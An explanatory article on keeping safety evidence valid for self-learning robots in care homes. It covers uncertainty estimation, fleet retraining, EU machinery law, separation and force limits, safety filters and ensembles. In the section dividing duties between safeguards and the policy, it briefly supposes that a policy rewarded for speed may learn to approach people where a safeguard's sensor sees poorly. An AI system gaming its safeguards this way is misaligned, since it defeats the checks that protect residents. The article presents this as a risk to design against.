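# Uncertainty quantification and continual assurance for self-learning robots that work among people

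## Why safety evidence can stop applying when a robot keeps learning

A self-learning robot changes its behaviour using data that it or its fleet gathers after deployment. The learning may happen on the robot itself, or in a data centre that sends a new version to every robot at once. Either way, the robot may behave differently a few weeks after its safety tests, so the results may no longer apply.

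Two branches of engineering deal with this problem. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates numerically how wrong a learned system may be, in one prediction or over thousands of tasks. *Continual assurance* keeps the evidence for a system's safety current while people use it, and withdraws the safety claim when the evidence no longer supports it. Both matter most for robots that work within arm's reach of people, because a wrong movement can hit someone's hand.

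### One handover, from image to action

In an invented example, a fleet of fifty robots works in care homes, fetching objects and handing them to residents. Each robot makes 40 handovers a day, so the fleet makes 2,000 a day and 14,000 a week. Every week the operator retrains the robots' policy on the fleet's logs. A *policy* is the learned function that maps what the robot senses, and any instruction, to its next action. The fleet's policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions.

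A resident asks for her glass of water. The robot's learned policy computes a short burst of movement commands from her instruction, images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and arm positions from sensors in the joints. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used bursts of 30 commands at 30 commands a second, or one second of motion, and the invented fleet does the same. A conventional controller carries out the commands, and a *safeguard* caps the speed of the arm. A safeguard is a function outside the learned policy that limits, overrides or stops it to prevent harm. After each burst, the cameras take new images and the cycle starts again.

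The hard part is handing her the glass. The gripper must open only once she has hold of it, and no camera shows this directly. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, that an image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its friction or state of contact uncertain. So the policy has to infer from how her fingers look whether she has a firm hold. If it wrongly infers that she does, the water spills in her lap. A complete attempt at a task like this, from start to success, failure or stop, is called a *rollout*.

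Suppose the operator tested version 12 of the policy over 1,000 handovers and counted three drops. How long that result stays useful depends on how the fleet learns.

### Four ways to learn, or not, after deployment

| Case | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Nothing in the policy, though the robot still reacts to what its cameras pick up | Never, until someone replaces it |
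| Periodic retraining and release | Every robot moves from one numbered version to the next | Every few weeks or months; weekly in the invented fleet |
| Fleet learning from pooled logs | A shared policy that goes on training while the robots work | Many times in a working day |
| Adaptation on the robot | One robot's own policy, or its stored memory | Potentially after every attempt |

The American company Figure provided an example of the fixed case in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure used one fixed version of its policy per task to tidy rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that it had kept out of the training data. The company reported a 56% success rate on whole tasks in a controlled comparison, which no outside reviewer has checked. The rate is modest, but because the versions were fixed, it is clear which policies it describes.

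In periodic retraining, engineers collect logs, train a new version on them, and deploy it. Wang and colleagues ran one such method as a comparison. They collected about 60 robot-hours with the first version, trained, collected another 60 hours with the second version, and trained again. They object that this cycle responds slowly when conditions change. But it leaves time for testing between training and use, and Gao and colleagues require that new weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts) be validated before release. The invented fleet uses periodic retraining, pooling the logs of all fifty robots but releasing a new policy only once a week.

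Wang and colleagues' system largely removes the pause. Sixteen two-armed robots worked on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea, and uploaded each finished attempt to a central computer. The computer trained continuously on these uploads and sent the latest policy to all the robots every 50 training steps. The median delivery took 38 seconds in an eight-hour run, and each robot switched to the new policy at its next attempt. The average score reached 0.95 with about four hours of this training. On the longer tasks it was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on human demonstrations.

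*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with up to 96 robots, in which success at packing a phone into its box rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (118 of 120 trials). Individual robots could run different versions of the policy at the same time, so a failure rate for the whole fleet would have been an average over several policies. Operators stood by in both experiments to step in or reset the scene, and neither experiment was a public service. If the care-home fleet failed as often as the robots did in those 120 trials, it would fail about 33 times a day.

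Safety evidence is hardest to carry over when each robot adapts on its own. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one of the comparison methods trained a small correcting network on a single robot, on top of a frozen VLA, and raised success at a phone-charging task from 60.0% to 75.8%. If the fifty robots in the care homes learned this way, they would soon be running fifty different policies, and a test of one would not strictly cover another. A robot can also learn without retraining, because its memory can keep records or skills for later use, as Gao and colleagues note. If a care-home robot stores the fact that the resident in room 9 takes her cup with her left hand, it has learned something, but its network's version number stays the same.

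### Terms for doubt and for evidence

The robot opens its gripper based on an estimate, and part of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from people. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) observed in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that the speed at which one person hands something to another depends on their physical abilities, the object (a glass of water or a hot bowl of soup) and intent. A slow movement may be a warning to take care, or reluctance to let go. The same resident may take the same glass quickly one day and hesitantly the next. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, meaning variation in the world that more data would not remove. With a year of logs, the robot could estimate the range of this variation more accurately, but the range would be just as wide.

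*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable data could reduce it. For example, a new resident may have a tremor that makes her closed hand look like an open one, and the robot's logs may include nobody like her. Fifty careful handovers with her would help, but even fifty thousand with the other residents might not. An operator can collect data to reduce epistemic uncertainty, but has to design around aleatoric uncertainty, for instance by keeping the gripper closed until the wrist sensors register a steady pull. The boundary between the two also depends on the equipment, since a pressure pad in the gripper would let the robot predict some of the variation that looks random on camera.

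*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the policy assigns a 95% probability of a firm hold to 2,000 of the week's handovers. If that figure is well calibrated, the resident had a firm hold in about 1,900 of them and did not in about 100. If the resident did not have a firm hold in 300, a robot following the rule "open at 95%" lets go too early three times as often as its designer intended. Probabilities that are accurate on average can still be too low for residents with steady hands and too high for the resident with the tremor. *Calibration data* are the examples engineers use to set such a threshold or bound.

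Anyone who sets next week's threshold from last week's data assumes that the two weeks are alike. The formal version of this assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the records z₁, …, zₙ is equally probable. Conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's error scores into bounds with a stated coverage rate, depends on this assumption. The weekly release can break exchangeability at a known moment, because the handover records before and after it come from different policies.

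*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to gather the safety evidence and the cases the robot now encounters. For example, the operator tested the robot in July with light plastic tumblers, but in December the kitchen serves cocoa in heavy mugs.

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which the evidence holds. For the invented fleet, the claim might be that fewer than one handover in 100 ends in a drop. It would apply to a stated *operating domain*, meaning the places, tasks, people and conditions for which the operator makes the claim, such as dining rooms with seated residents and cold drinks. The three drops in 1,000 are evidence. The assumptions include that the robots still run version 12 and that the residents in the test resembled the residents the fleet serves. In *Just-in-Time Certification*,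 Rushby (2007) separated two doubts that an assurance case has to address, the chance of the bad outcome and the chance that the assurance work itself was faulty. This is why some claims state both a failure rate and a level of confidence, as in "95% confidence that the system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000".

### How the evidence comes loose

The three drops remain a true record of the test, but they may not reliably predict next week's handovers.

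Safety evidence can stop applying when a robot's surroundings change. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk, who directs research at Sunday Robotics, described homes as changing environments and warned that a robot may look capable only because it is in a familiar place. If somebody moves the dining tables, for example, the robot might now approach half the residents from behind. This can happen with a fixed policy as easily as with one that keeps learning.

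Safety evidence can also stop applying when the robot changes. A new version may be better on average but worse at a particular task. Wang and colleagues tried a variant of their system with a simpler way of estimating the value of an action. Further learning on the robots raised that variant's average score over eight tasks from 0.84 to 0.88, but its success at restocking a freezer fell from 1.00 to 0.92. A fall of that size may be chance, but an operator who read only the average would not have known to investigate it. In an extreme form of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, training on new data erodes an earlier skill. Hardware also wears and differs between robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports tests on two robots that had contributed no training data, because machines of the same model vary in hardware and calibration.

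Safety evidence can also stop applying when people change their behaviour in response to the robot. Eder and colleagues noted that people tend to credit a moving machine that adapts to them with social abilities like their own, and that only experience modifies this expectation. Care home residents get a lot of that experience. Suppose version 12 of a robot lets go of a glass slightly late, so residents learn to tug. Version 13 trains on logs of those tugs and opens the gripper at the first light pull. This works well for everyone who tugs on purpose, but when a resident brushes the glass while reaching for her spectacles, the gripper opens then too. This can happen even if nobody has altered the room and version 13 has passed every test that the staff ran on one another.

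Machine learning researchers know that a learner's actions can change the conditions it operates in. Anqi Liu treated such shifts as a distinct problem in a talk for a workshop at RSS (2025), a robotics conference. These shifts are more serious among people than in a warehouse, because the person who adapts to the robot is also the person who can get hurt. Trials with volunteers who have just met the robot cannot capture habits that residents form over months. Even a good safety record can lead to accidents, because residents may stop watching the glass after a long spell without a spill and no longer catch the robot's small errors.

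Adaptation probably often helps, since people learn to wait for the arm and keep their elbows out of its way. But the old test can't show whether adaptation will make the residents more or less safe, and the next release may undo whatever they have learned. The success rates from the fleet experiments can't show this either, because they measure completed tasks, such as packing phones and restocking shelves, rather than safety.

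### From the finished machine to checks at run time

For a long time, robot makers avoided nearly all of this by keeping robots behind fences. Eder and colleagues recount that industrial robots worked in closed areas, and their makers demonstrated safety by showing that the isolation worked, which is usually much easier than showing anything about the robot. A robot that hands things to people cannot stay behind a fence, so its makers have to offer evidence about the technology itself. The assumptions of conventional certification make this difficult. Rushby described certification in 2007 as a design-stage activity, which presupposes that the system is fixed and that its designers can foresee and counter every circumstance. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) adds that certifiers traditionally expect the software, its context and the supporting documents in final form, whereas adaptive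 systems change their functions during operation.

His proposal, *just-in-time certification*, was to move some of the checking into the running system. Suppose software must follow a fixed protocol whenever it uses a critical resource. Engineers could prove in advance that it always will, or they could use the same written protocol to generate a monitor that blocks any interaction that breaks it. A check at run time has to consider only the present state and what can follow from it, whereas designers working in advance have to consider every state the system might ever reach. Only automated calculations can move to run time in this way, so human judgement has to stay at the design stage.

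Eder and colleagues applied the idea to robotic co-workers in 2014. A draft international specification for collaborative robots, TS 15066, called for the hardware, software, workplace and task to be final before the hazard analysis. They thought this conflicted with having workers teach a robot on the spot, because the task to be assessed does not exist yet when the analysis is done. A safe demonstration also does not guarantee that the robot will act safely, because a robot whose hand differs from the demonstrator's may reach the same goal by a different motion. They concluded that at least part of the assurance of each task may have to move to run time, using safety constraints inside the learning algorithm and monitors for individual tasks. This would supplement the work done at design time. Their position paper included no experiment, and they said it raised more questions than it answered.

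Later work has made the proposal more concrete. *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, by Larsen, Ali and colleagues, describes a project that began in January 2024 on robots that plan changes to their own software. The usual alternative is to develop a new version and pay for certification again. Before carrying out a planned change, the system tests it in simulation and, where necessary, in experiments on the robot. A separate checker on the robot guards against mistaken assumptions behind these tests. The paper puts "guarantee" in quotation marks because false sensor readings would still give the system a false picture of the situation.

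That caveat matters a good deal for handovers. Rushby's monitor compares behaviour with a written rule, such as "open the gripper only when the resident has hold of the glass". The rule is easy to write, but no sensor directly measures whether the resident has hold of the glass. A learned model has to estimate it, and a new mug, a new release or a new habit can also change that model's error rate. The organisers of the RSS workshop saw statistical uncertainty quantification as the approach that scales to robots this complex, and listed how its methods can deal with distribution shift as an open question.

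## Setting the safety claim and the limits that learning may not cross

Before anyone can measure how often the gripper opens too early, the operator has to decide how often would be too often. The answer belongs in the safety claim at the top of the assurance case. "The robot hands over objects safely" will not do, because no test result could contradict it. For the invented care-home fleet, a testable claim might have these parts:

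| Part of the claim | Entry for the invented fleet |
|---|---|
| Harm | An object falls because the gripper opened before the resident had hold of it |
| Rate | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Unit of exposure | One handover |
| Operating domain | Seated residents, dining rooms, cold drinks in the homes' plastic tumblers |
| Confidence | 95% |

### Choosing the harm, the unit and the domain

The harm in the safety claim has to be an event that staff or sensors can record. The operator cares most about injuries, but a bruise may not show until the next morning, and nobody might connect it with the robot. It is more practical to count falling glasses, or contacts above a set force, and to argue separately that these events correlate with injuries.

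Severity also matters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. Its criteria for deciding which types of machine need stricter checks include whether the harm is reversible, how many people it could affect, how often and for how long they face the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. These criteria also make a good checklist for a single robot. The harm from cold water spilled in a resident's lap is reversible, but a broken hip at 85 may not be, and a resident in a wheelchair cannot easily move out of the arm's way. The operator therefore needs one claim for spills and a much stricter one for blows and falls.

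A learning robot can change the unit of exposure, here the handover. Suppose that after retraining it brings the tumbler, the lid and the straw in three handovers instead of one. If only tumblers spill, the spill rate per handover falls to a third, although the number of spills stays the same. The claim therefore has to define a handover, for instance as everything the robot brings in answer to one request. A fleet-wide rate of 1 in 100 is also compatible with a rate of 1 in 10 for the resident with the tremor, if she receives few enough of the handovers.

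A narrow operating domain makes a claim easier to support, but people do not stay inside it. The manufacturer's risk assessment under the European Union's Regulation has to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes unintended uses that result from readily predictable human behaviour. In a care home, someone will predictably stand up halfway through a handover or grab the robot's arm to steady herself. An operator who limits the claim to "seated residents" does not have to show a drop rate for standing ones, but the robot still has to do something safe when a resident stands up.

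If the true drop rate is above the limit, a valid test at 95% confidence will wrongly pass the robot at most one time in twenty. This bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for errors caused by a faulty log or by testing with the wrong tumblers.

### Dividing the claim between the safeguards and the policy

A limit of 1 in 100 allows 20 drops a day across the fleet, or 140 a week. That may be tolerable for cold water in plastic tumblers, but nobody would accept it for blows to the head. The operator might claim fewer than one blow to the head per million handovers, which is less than about one every 500 days. Each version of the policy makes only 14,000 handovers before the next one replaces it, so counting alone could never confirm that rate for a single version.

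The solution is to use safeguards that stay the same from week to week to protect against rare, severe harms, and to rely on the policy to limit frequent, mild harms, which the operator can measure.

| Harm | What the safeguard does | What remains for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone on its way | Slows or stops the arm when a person is too close | Choosing paths that seldom trigger a stop |
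| Contact during the handover is too hard | Limits force and speed | Moving gently and at the right moment |
| The glass falls | Keeps the gripper shut until the wrist registers a steady pull | Judging whether the resident has hold |
| The robot topples onto someone | Brings the robot to a stable posture | Avoiding awkward reaches |
| The resident gets the wrong object | Nothing, unless someone adds an identity check | Recognising the person and the object |

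This division works only if learning cannot alter the safeguard. Every motor command must pass through the safeguard, and the training process must not be able to change its settings. Learning can also alter the safeguard through its inputs. If the safeguard finds people with the same camera network that the operator retrains every week, it changes every week too, even if its code stays the same. A policy can also learn to work around a fixed safeguard. If training rewards fast deliveries and the safeguard slows the arm whenever its sensor detects a person, the policy may learn to favour approaches from the side that the sensor covers badly.

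### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a robot that learns

The Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It does not use the word "robot", as Mahler notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024), but most robots meet its definition of machinery, apart from exclusions such as certain household appliances. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, contains the duties most directly relevant to learning.

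Under that section of the European Union's law, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. A safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Even during the learning phase, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The machine may still learn within the limits. If the invented fleet has a speed cap of 0.5 m/s near people, its policy may learn to move the robots more slowly, but neither retraining nor a nurse may raise the cap.

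Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy also must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The movement space is fairly easy to enforce, because a controller can compare the arm's position with a map. The task space is harder. Mahler points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, that tasks change with their commands, and that a software update or a new hand may extend what the robot can do. He expects technical standards to resolve this. A VLA makes the task space even harder to enforce, because if a resident asks the robot to cut her toast, the policy may well try. The operator would need a list of permitted tasks and objects, enforced by something other than the policy.

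The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that is foreseeable when it goes on the market. For the care-home fleet, these changes would include faster handovers and earlier release of the glass, since retraining on successful deliveries is likely to produce both.

A self-evolving machine with software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year after collection. A log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must also cover five years from each upload. Both records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They may also omit the data an investigator most wants. If the learned policy is not itself a safety system, the one-year duty does not clearly cover its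 decision to open the gripper, and the five-year log may not include the weekly policy versions. An operator who wants to explain spilled drinks will have to keep more records than these duties require. Mahler adds that data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data, and logs from a care home contain many pictures of residents.

Finally, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it inherently safe. The text gives no method for doing this. A sensible reading for the invented fleet is that staff can stop a robot, narrow its tasks or return it to an earlier policy version. The earlier version should probably be stored on the robot because, under another section of the annex, a lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.

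### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery, set out in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I, that require third-party assessment. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components, and systems embedded in a machine, "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The manufacturer must have these assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks conformity with the law.

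When a learning system is embedded in a machine, the notified body assesses only that system and not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, in which time the invented fleet would go through about 260 policy versions. A certificate for a fixed safeguard could stay meaningful for that long, but it is much less clear what a certificate for the weekly policy would certify after the first week. Whether a retrained version counts as a "substantial modification" of the machine is a matter for the release decision.

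The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a broad reading that covers any system that acquired its behaviour through machine learning, even if its parameters have been frozen since training. On that reading, a fixed neural network that detects people near a machine would need a notified body. Intertek argues that learned systems are hard to predict whether or not they keep learning. The Regulation's recitals offer some support for this view, since, as Mahler reports, they justify the stricter rules by data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network can have all four. Intertek sells assurance for AI systems, so it stands to gain from a broad reading.

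A narrower reading fits the wording better. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, both of which identify the products that need a notified body. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the first. The passages on a "learning phase" and on the "intended evolution" of behaviour over a machine's life also suggest that the legislators were thinking of changes after sale.

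The invented fleet does not clearly fit either reading, because its policy is frozen between weekly releases. The operator can avoid much of the dispute by keeping machine learning out of the safety functions, because Part A applies only where machine learning ensures one. The dispute would still matter for the duty on task and movement space, which applies to self-evolving control systems whether or not the learned part has a safety function. It also matters for person detection. Protective devices that detect people are in Part B of the annex, where the manufacturer may declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. A detector that counts as self-evolving moves to Part A, which requires a notified body.

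Official guidance on AI was still pending in April 2026, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group endorsed four partial chapters of the Commission's guide, including one on the five-year software log. The drafts on AI safety functions did not yet have full approval. The Commission's guide will not be binding.

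### What moved out of the AI Act

Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a robot was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to such systems, including the rule that classifies a system as high-risk.

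The Commission must recreate the rest within the Machinery Regulation by adopting *delegated acts*, which are secondary laws made under powers that the main law grants, to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements would have started to cover such products. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For a robot that keeps learning, monitoring after sale may be the most important of these. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer may rely on those adopted under the AI Act.

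EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise obligations rather than remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Some guidance from before July is out of date. For example, the notified bodies' sheets still direct them to check learned safety functions against the AI Act.

The amendment also tightened the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps decide what counts as high-risk. The definition covers components that fulfil a safety function, meaning that their intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and any component whose failure endangers health and safety. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for convenience or user assistance. It is hard to argue that this exclusion applies to a policy that fetches drinks if the operator relies on it to judge that a resident has a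 firm hold on a cup of hot tea.

### The robot standards

Standards translate these general duties into test methods and numbers. A manufacturer that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has formally referenced, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. In April 2026 the European Commission was completing a review of about 670 machinery standards, and planned to mark restrictions where an older standard does not meet new requirements such as those on AI. At a meeting that month, France objected that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk assessment, would allow alternatives to physical guards that the Regulation does not. This issue matters for any robot that has to work without a fence. The group agreed that the draft needed to be brought into line with the Regulation.

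ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, and it incorporates the guidance on collaborative work from TS 15066, which Eder and colleagues had discussed in draft. ISO 13482 is closer to the care-home fleet because its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. The planned ISO 25785-1 is for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, such as those on two legs. China has organised its standards work by type of machine, and its framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI includes a branch for safety and ethics.

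The safeguards in these standards do not depend on how the policy works, which is why they suit a policy that changes.

### Keeping a distance

*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop before contact. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person many times a second. The controller calculates the distance the robot needs to stop in time, and slows or stops the robot if the measured distance is smaller. Movement resumes once the person moves away.

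The required distance S adds up everything that could close the gap:

S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_s + C + Z_p + Z_r

Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the robot's reaction time and t_s its stopping time. C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z_p and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. The factor of ½ assumes that the robot brakes evenly. With illustrative values:

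| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.640 m |
| The robot moves before braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.050 m |
| The robot moves while braking | ½ × 0.5 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.075 m |
| Intrusion allowance | | 0.100 m |
| Uncertainty in the person's position | | 0.050 m |
| Uncertainty in the robot's position | | 0.010 m |
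| **Required distance** | | **0.925 m** |

Now suppose that the person detector's error can reach 0.20 m, not 0.05 m as the operator thought, perhaps because blankets and walking frames reduce its accuracy. The required distance rises to 1.075 m. If the controller still uses 0.925 m, the robot may start braking 15 cm too late, although neither the arm nor its brakes have changed.

Slowing the arm alone makes up for little of this. If reaction and stopping times stay the same, halving the arm's speed shortens the required distance by about 6 cm, and even at very low speed the robot would need 0.95 m. Stopping faster helps more, because each tenth of a second saved shortens the distance by at least 16 cm, which is how far the person walks in that time. A trustworthy figure for the detection error would also help, and conformal prediction can supply one under certain assumptions.

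### Limiting the force of contact

A robot that has to stay a metre away cannot hand anyone a glass, so the last part of the handover needs another safeguard, which allows contact but limits its force. Engineers distinguish a brief knock, after which the hand can recoil, from a squeeze, in which the gripper traps the hand against a table. TS 15066 gave limits for different parts of the body. For the hand, it allowed 280 N in a brief knock and 140 N in a squeeze.

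To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers can treat the hand as a spring. A knock at speed v produces a peak force of about

F = v √(μk)

where k is the stiffness of the hand and μ combines the moving masses of the hand and the robot: μ = m_h m_r / (m_h + m_r). Take a hand of 0.6 kg, a robot arm with an effective mass of 3 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. Then μ is 0.5 kg, and a knock at 0.5 m/s gives a peak of about 97 N.

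That is well under 280 N, but the published limits come largely from pain tests on healthy adults. Care-home residents may have thin skin, brittle bones or a drip in the back of the hand. If the operator set a limit of only 70 N for them, the arm would have to slow to about 0.36 m/s. The shape of the gripper also matters, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a smaller patch of skin.

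The controller enforces the limit by capping the speed near people and stopping or reversing the arm when its sensors register too much force. The force of a squeeze depends less on speed than on how hard the motors keep pushing, so limiting it requires a separate cap on motor force.

### Filtering the policy's commands

Stopping outright is a blunt response, and a robot that keeps freezing beside the dining table is not much use. A *safety filter* changes the policy's commands only as far as necessary. It relies on a function h(x) of the robot's state x, which is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter permits only commands that satisfy a *control barrier condition*:

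dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge h is large, so the robot may approach the edge quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at the edge it is zero.

Suppose the gripper must stay at least 0.30 m from a resident's face, so h is the distance to the face minus 0.30 m. With α at 2 per second and the gripper 0.50 m away, h is 0.20 m and the gripper may approach at up to 0.40 m/s. If the policy commands 0.50 m/s, the filter substitutes 0.40 m/s, the nearest permitted command, but it would leave a command of 0.20 m/s unchanged. The same calculation works for a whole arm. If the arm's motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the condition is linear in u, and a computer can find the nearest permitted command in each control cycle.

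The calculation above assumed that the resident keeps still. To allow for model error, engineers choose a bound ε on how far the predicted dh/dt may be from the true one, and subtract it:

predicted dh/dt − ε ≥ −αh

If the resident might lean forward at up to 0.15 m/s, ε is 0.15 m/s. At 0.50 m from her face, the gripper may now approach at only 0.25 m/s, and it stops at 0.375 m. If she leans closer than that, the filter makes the arm back away.

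The guarantee holds only if the margin is a true bound, the distance measurement includes an allowance for its own error, and the arm can brake as hard as the condition requires. The invented fleet's policy issues commands in one-second bursts, so the filter has to check every command within the burst using fresh measurements. If the hardware or the payload changes, engineers may also have to repair the proof behind the filter.

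If the logs used for retraining contain only the filtered movements, the next policy learns from them as though the previous policy had chosen them. The operator should store both the original command and the corrected one, because a policy that needs more correction every week is getting worse, even if the decline isn't visible in the filtered movements.

### When stopping means falling

A stop is a good fallback only if the robot is safe once it has stopped. An arm on a heavy wheeled base usually is, because brakes can lock its joints before the power goes off. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors correct its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls and may hit the person the stop was meant to protect.

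Under the European Union's Regulation, a normal stop ends by cutting the energy supply to the motors, but a manufacturer may provide an operational stop that keeps the power on, as long as the system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation or make the machine drop what it is holding. A two-legged robot therefore cannot rely only on cutting the power to stop safely, or only on keeping it on, because batteries fail.

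In a safer fallback, the arm stops reaching and the gripper keeps hold of the glass while the legs go on balancing. The robot then lowers itself into a crouch or sitting position that it can hold without power, and only then switches off its motors. This requires reserve energy and a balance controller outside the learned policy, because the robot may need the fallback when the policy has failed. If the robot has already lost its balance, the best it can do is fold its arms and fall away from people.

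Crouching also takes time. If the robot took two seconds to crouch and counted as hazardous until it finished, the person's share of the separation distance would grow from 0.64 m to 3.36 m, which is more space than most dining rooms have. Designers therefore have to treat a moving arm and a possible fall as separate hazards, each with its own separation distance.

### Harms without a collision

A robot can harm a resident even when every safeguard works. It might approach slowly, stop at the right distance, gently release a pill box into the resident's hand and withdraw, but the pills could belong to the resident at the next table. Giving a biscuit to someone with a nut allergy, or a glass of water to someone who can only swallow thickened drinks, can do the same kind of harm. A robot can also cause harm by leaving a glass just out of reach all afternoon.

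These harms need separate claims, each with its own rate. If the fleet handed over 100 medicines a day and got one in 1,000 wrong, some resident would receive the wrong medicine about every ten days. The simplest limit is to leave medicines out of the task space, but someone has to enforce it, because a VLA that can follow "bring me my water" can also follow "bring me my pills". If the operator does allow medicines, the gripper could stay locked until a scanner matches a code on the box with one on the resident's wristband. That check would stay the same from one release to the next.

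The people involved can catch some errors if they know what the robot is about to do. Where relevant, the Regulation requires self-evolving machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, and Mahler suggests that patients and family members may need their own forms of communication. A robot that says "This is your water, Mrs Jones" gives her a chance to object. A resident with dementia may not object, and a wristband scan cannot detect that the water is too hot or that she is not holding the glass securely. To catch errors like these, the robot depends on its learned model and on whether that model can estimate its own uncertainty.

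## Estimating how uncertain a learned policy is

Before it hands over a glass, a robot could report how confident it is as a single percentage. But several things can be uncertain at once, and each calls for a different response:

| What is uncertain | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No camera shows whether her fingers have closed round the glass | Another view, or a touch sensor |
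| The instruction | She asks for "my glass", and there are two on the table | A question |
| The person's next movement | She may take the glass now or finish her sentence first | Waiting |
| The action | The arm can pass to the left or the right of a vase | Nothing, since either route works |
| The outcome | The glass is wet and may slip | Drying it, or calling a member of staff |

Staff cannot choose between these responses from a report of 70% confidence. The number may also be low when nothing is wrong, because the policy has learned two good routes round the vase and assigns half the probability to each.

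One remedy is to score each input separately. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, did this in simulation with SmolVLA, a small VLA. They computed one unfamiliarity score for each camera, one for the instruction and one for the robot's readings of its own position. To measure how well the scores separated altered situations from normal ones, they used *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen altered situation scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

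When researchers shifted the reported position of the gripper by 3 cm, the separate score for the position input reached an AUROC of 1.00, while three scores for the policy as a whole reached only 0.50 to 0.62. When the robot received a familiar instruction about objects that were not in the scene, the whole-policy scores reached 0.93 to 1.00, but every separate score stayed at 0.50 because each input was familiar by itself. An operator would therefore want both kinds of score.

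### Splitting the variance with an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train for the same task, usually from different random starting weights or with the data in a different order. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree where the data leave it open.

Suppose two networks estimate the probability that a resident has hold of the glass. Let y be 1 if she has and 0 if she hasn't, and let θ stand for the weights of a network. The variance of the prediction then splits into two parts:

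Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The first part, the average of the variances that the networks predict, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance between the networks' predictions, estimates epistemic uncertainty. When a network predicts a probability p, its predicted variance is p(1 − p).

| Resident | Network A | Network B | Average | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
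|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Jones | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| New resident with a tremor | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A robot that reported only the average would give 50% for both women, although more training data would probably help only with the new resident.

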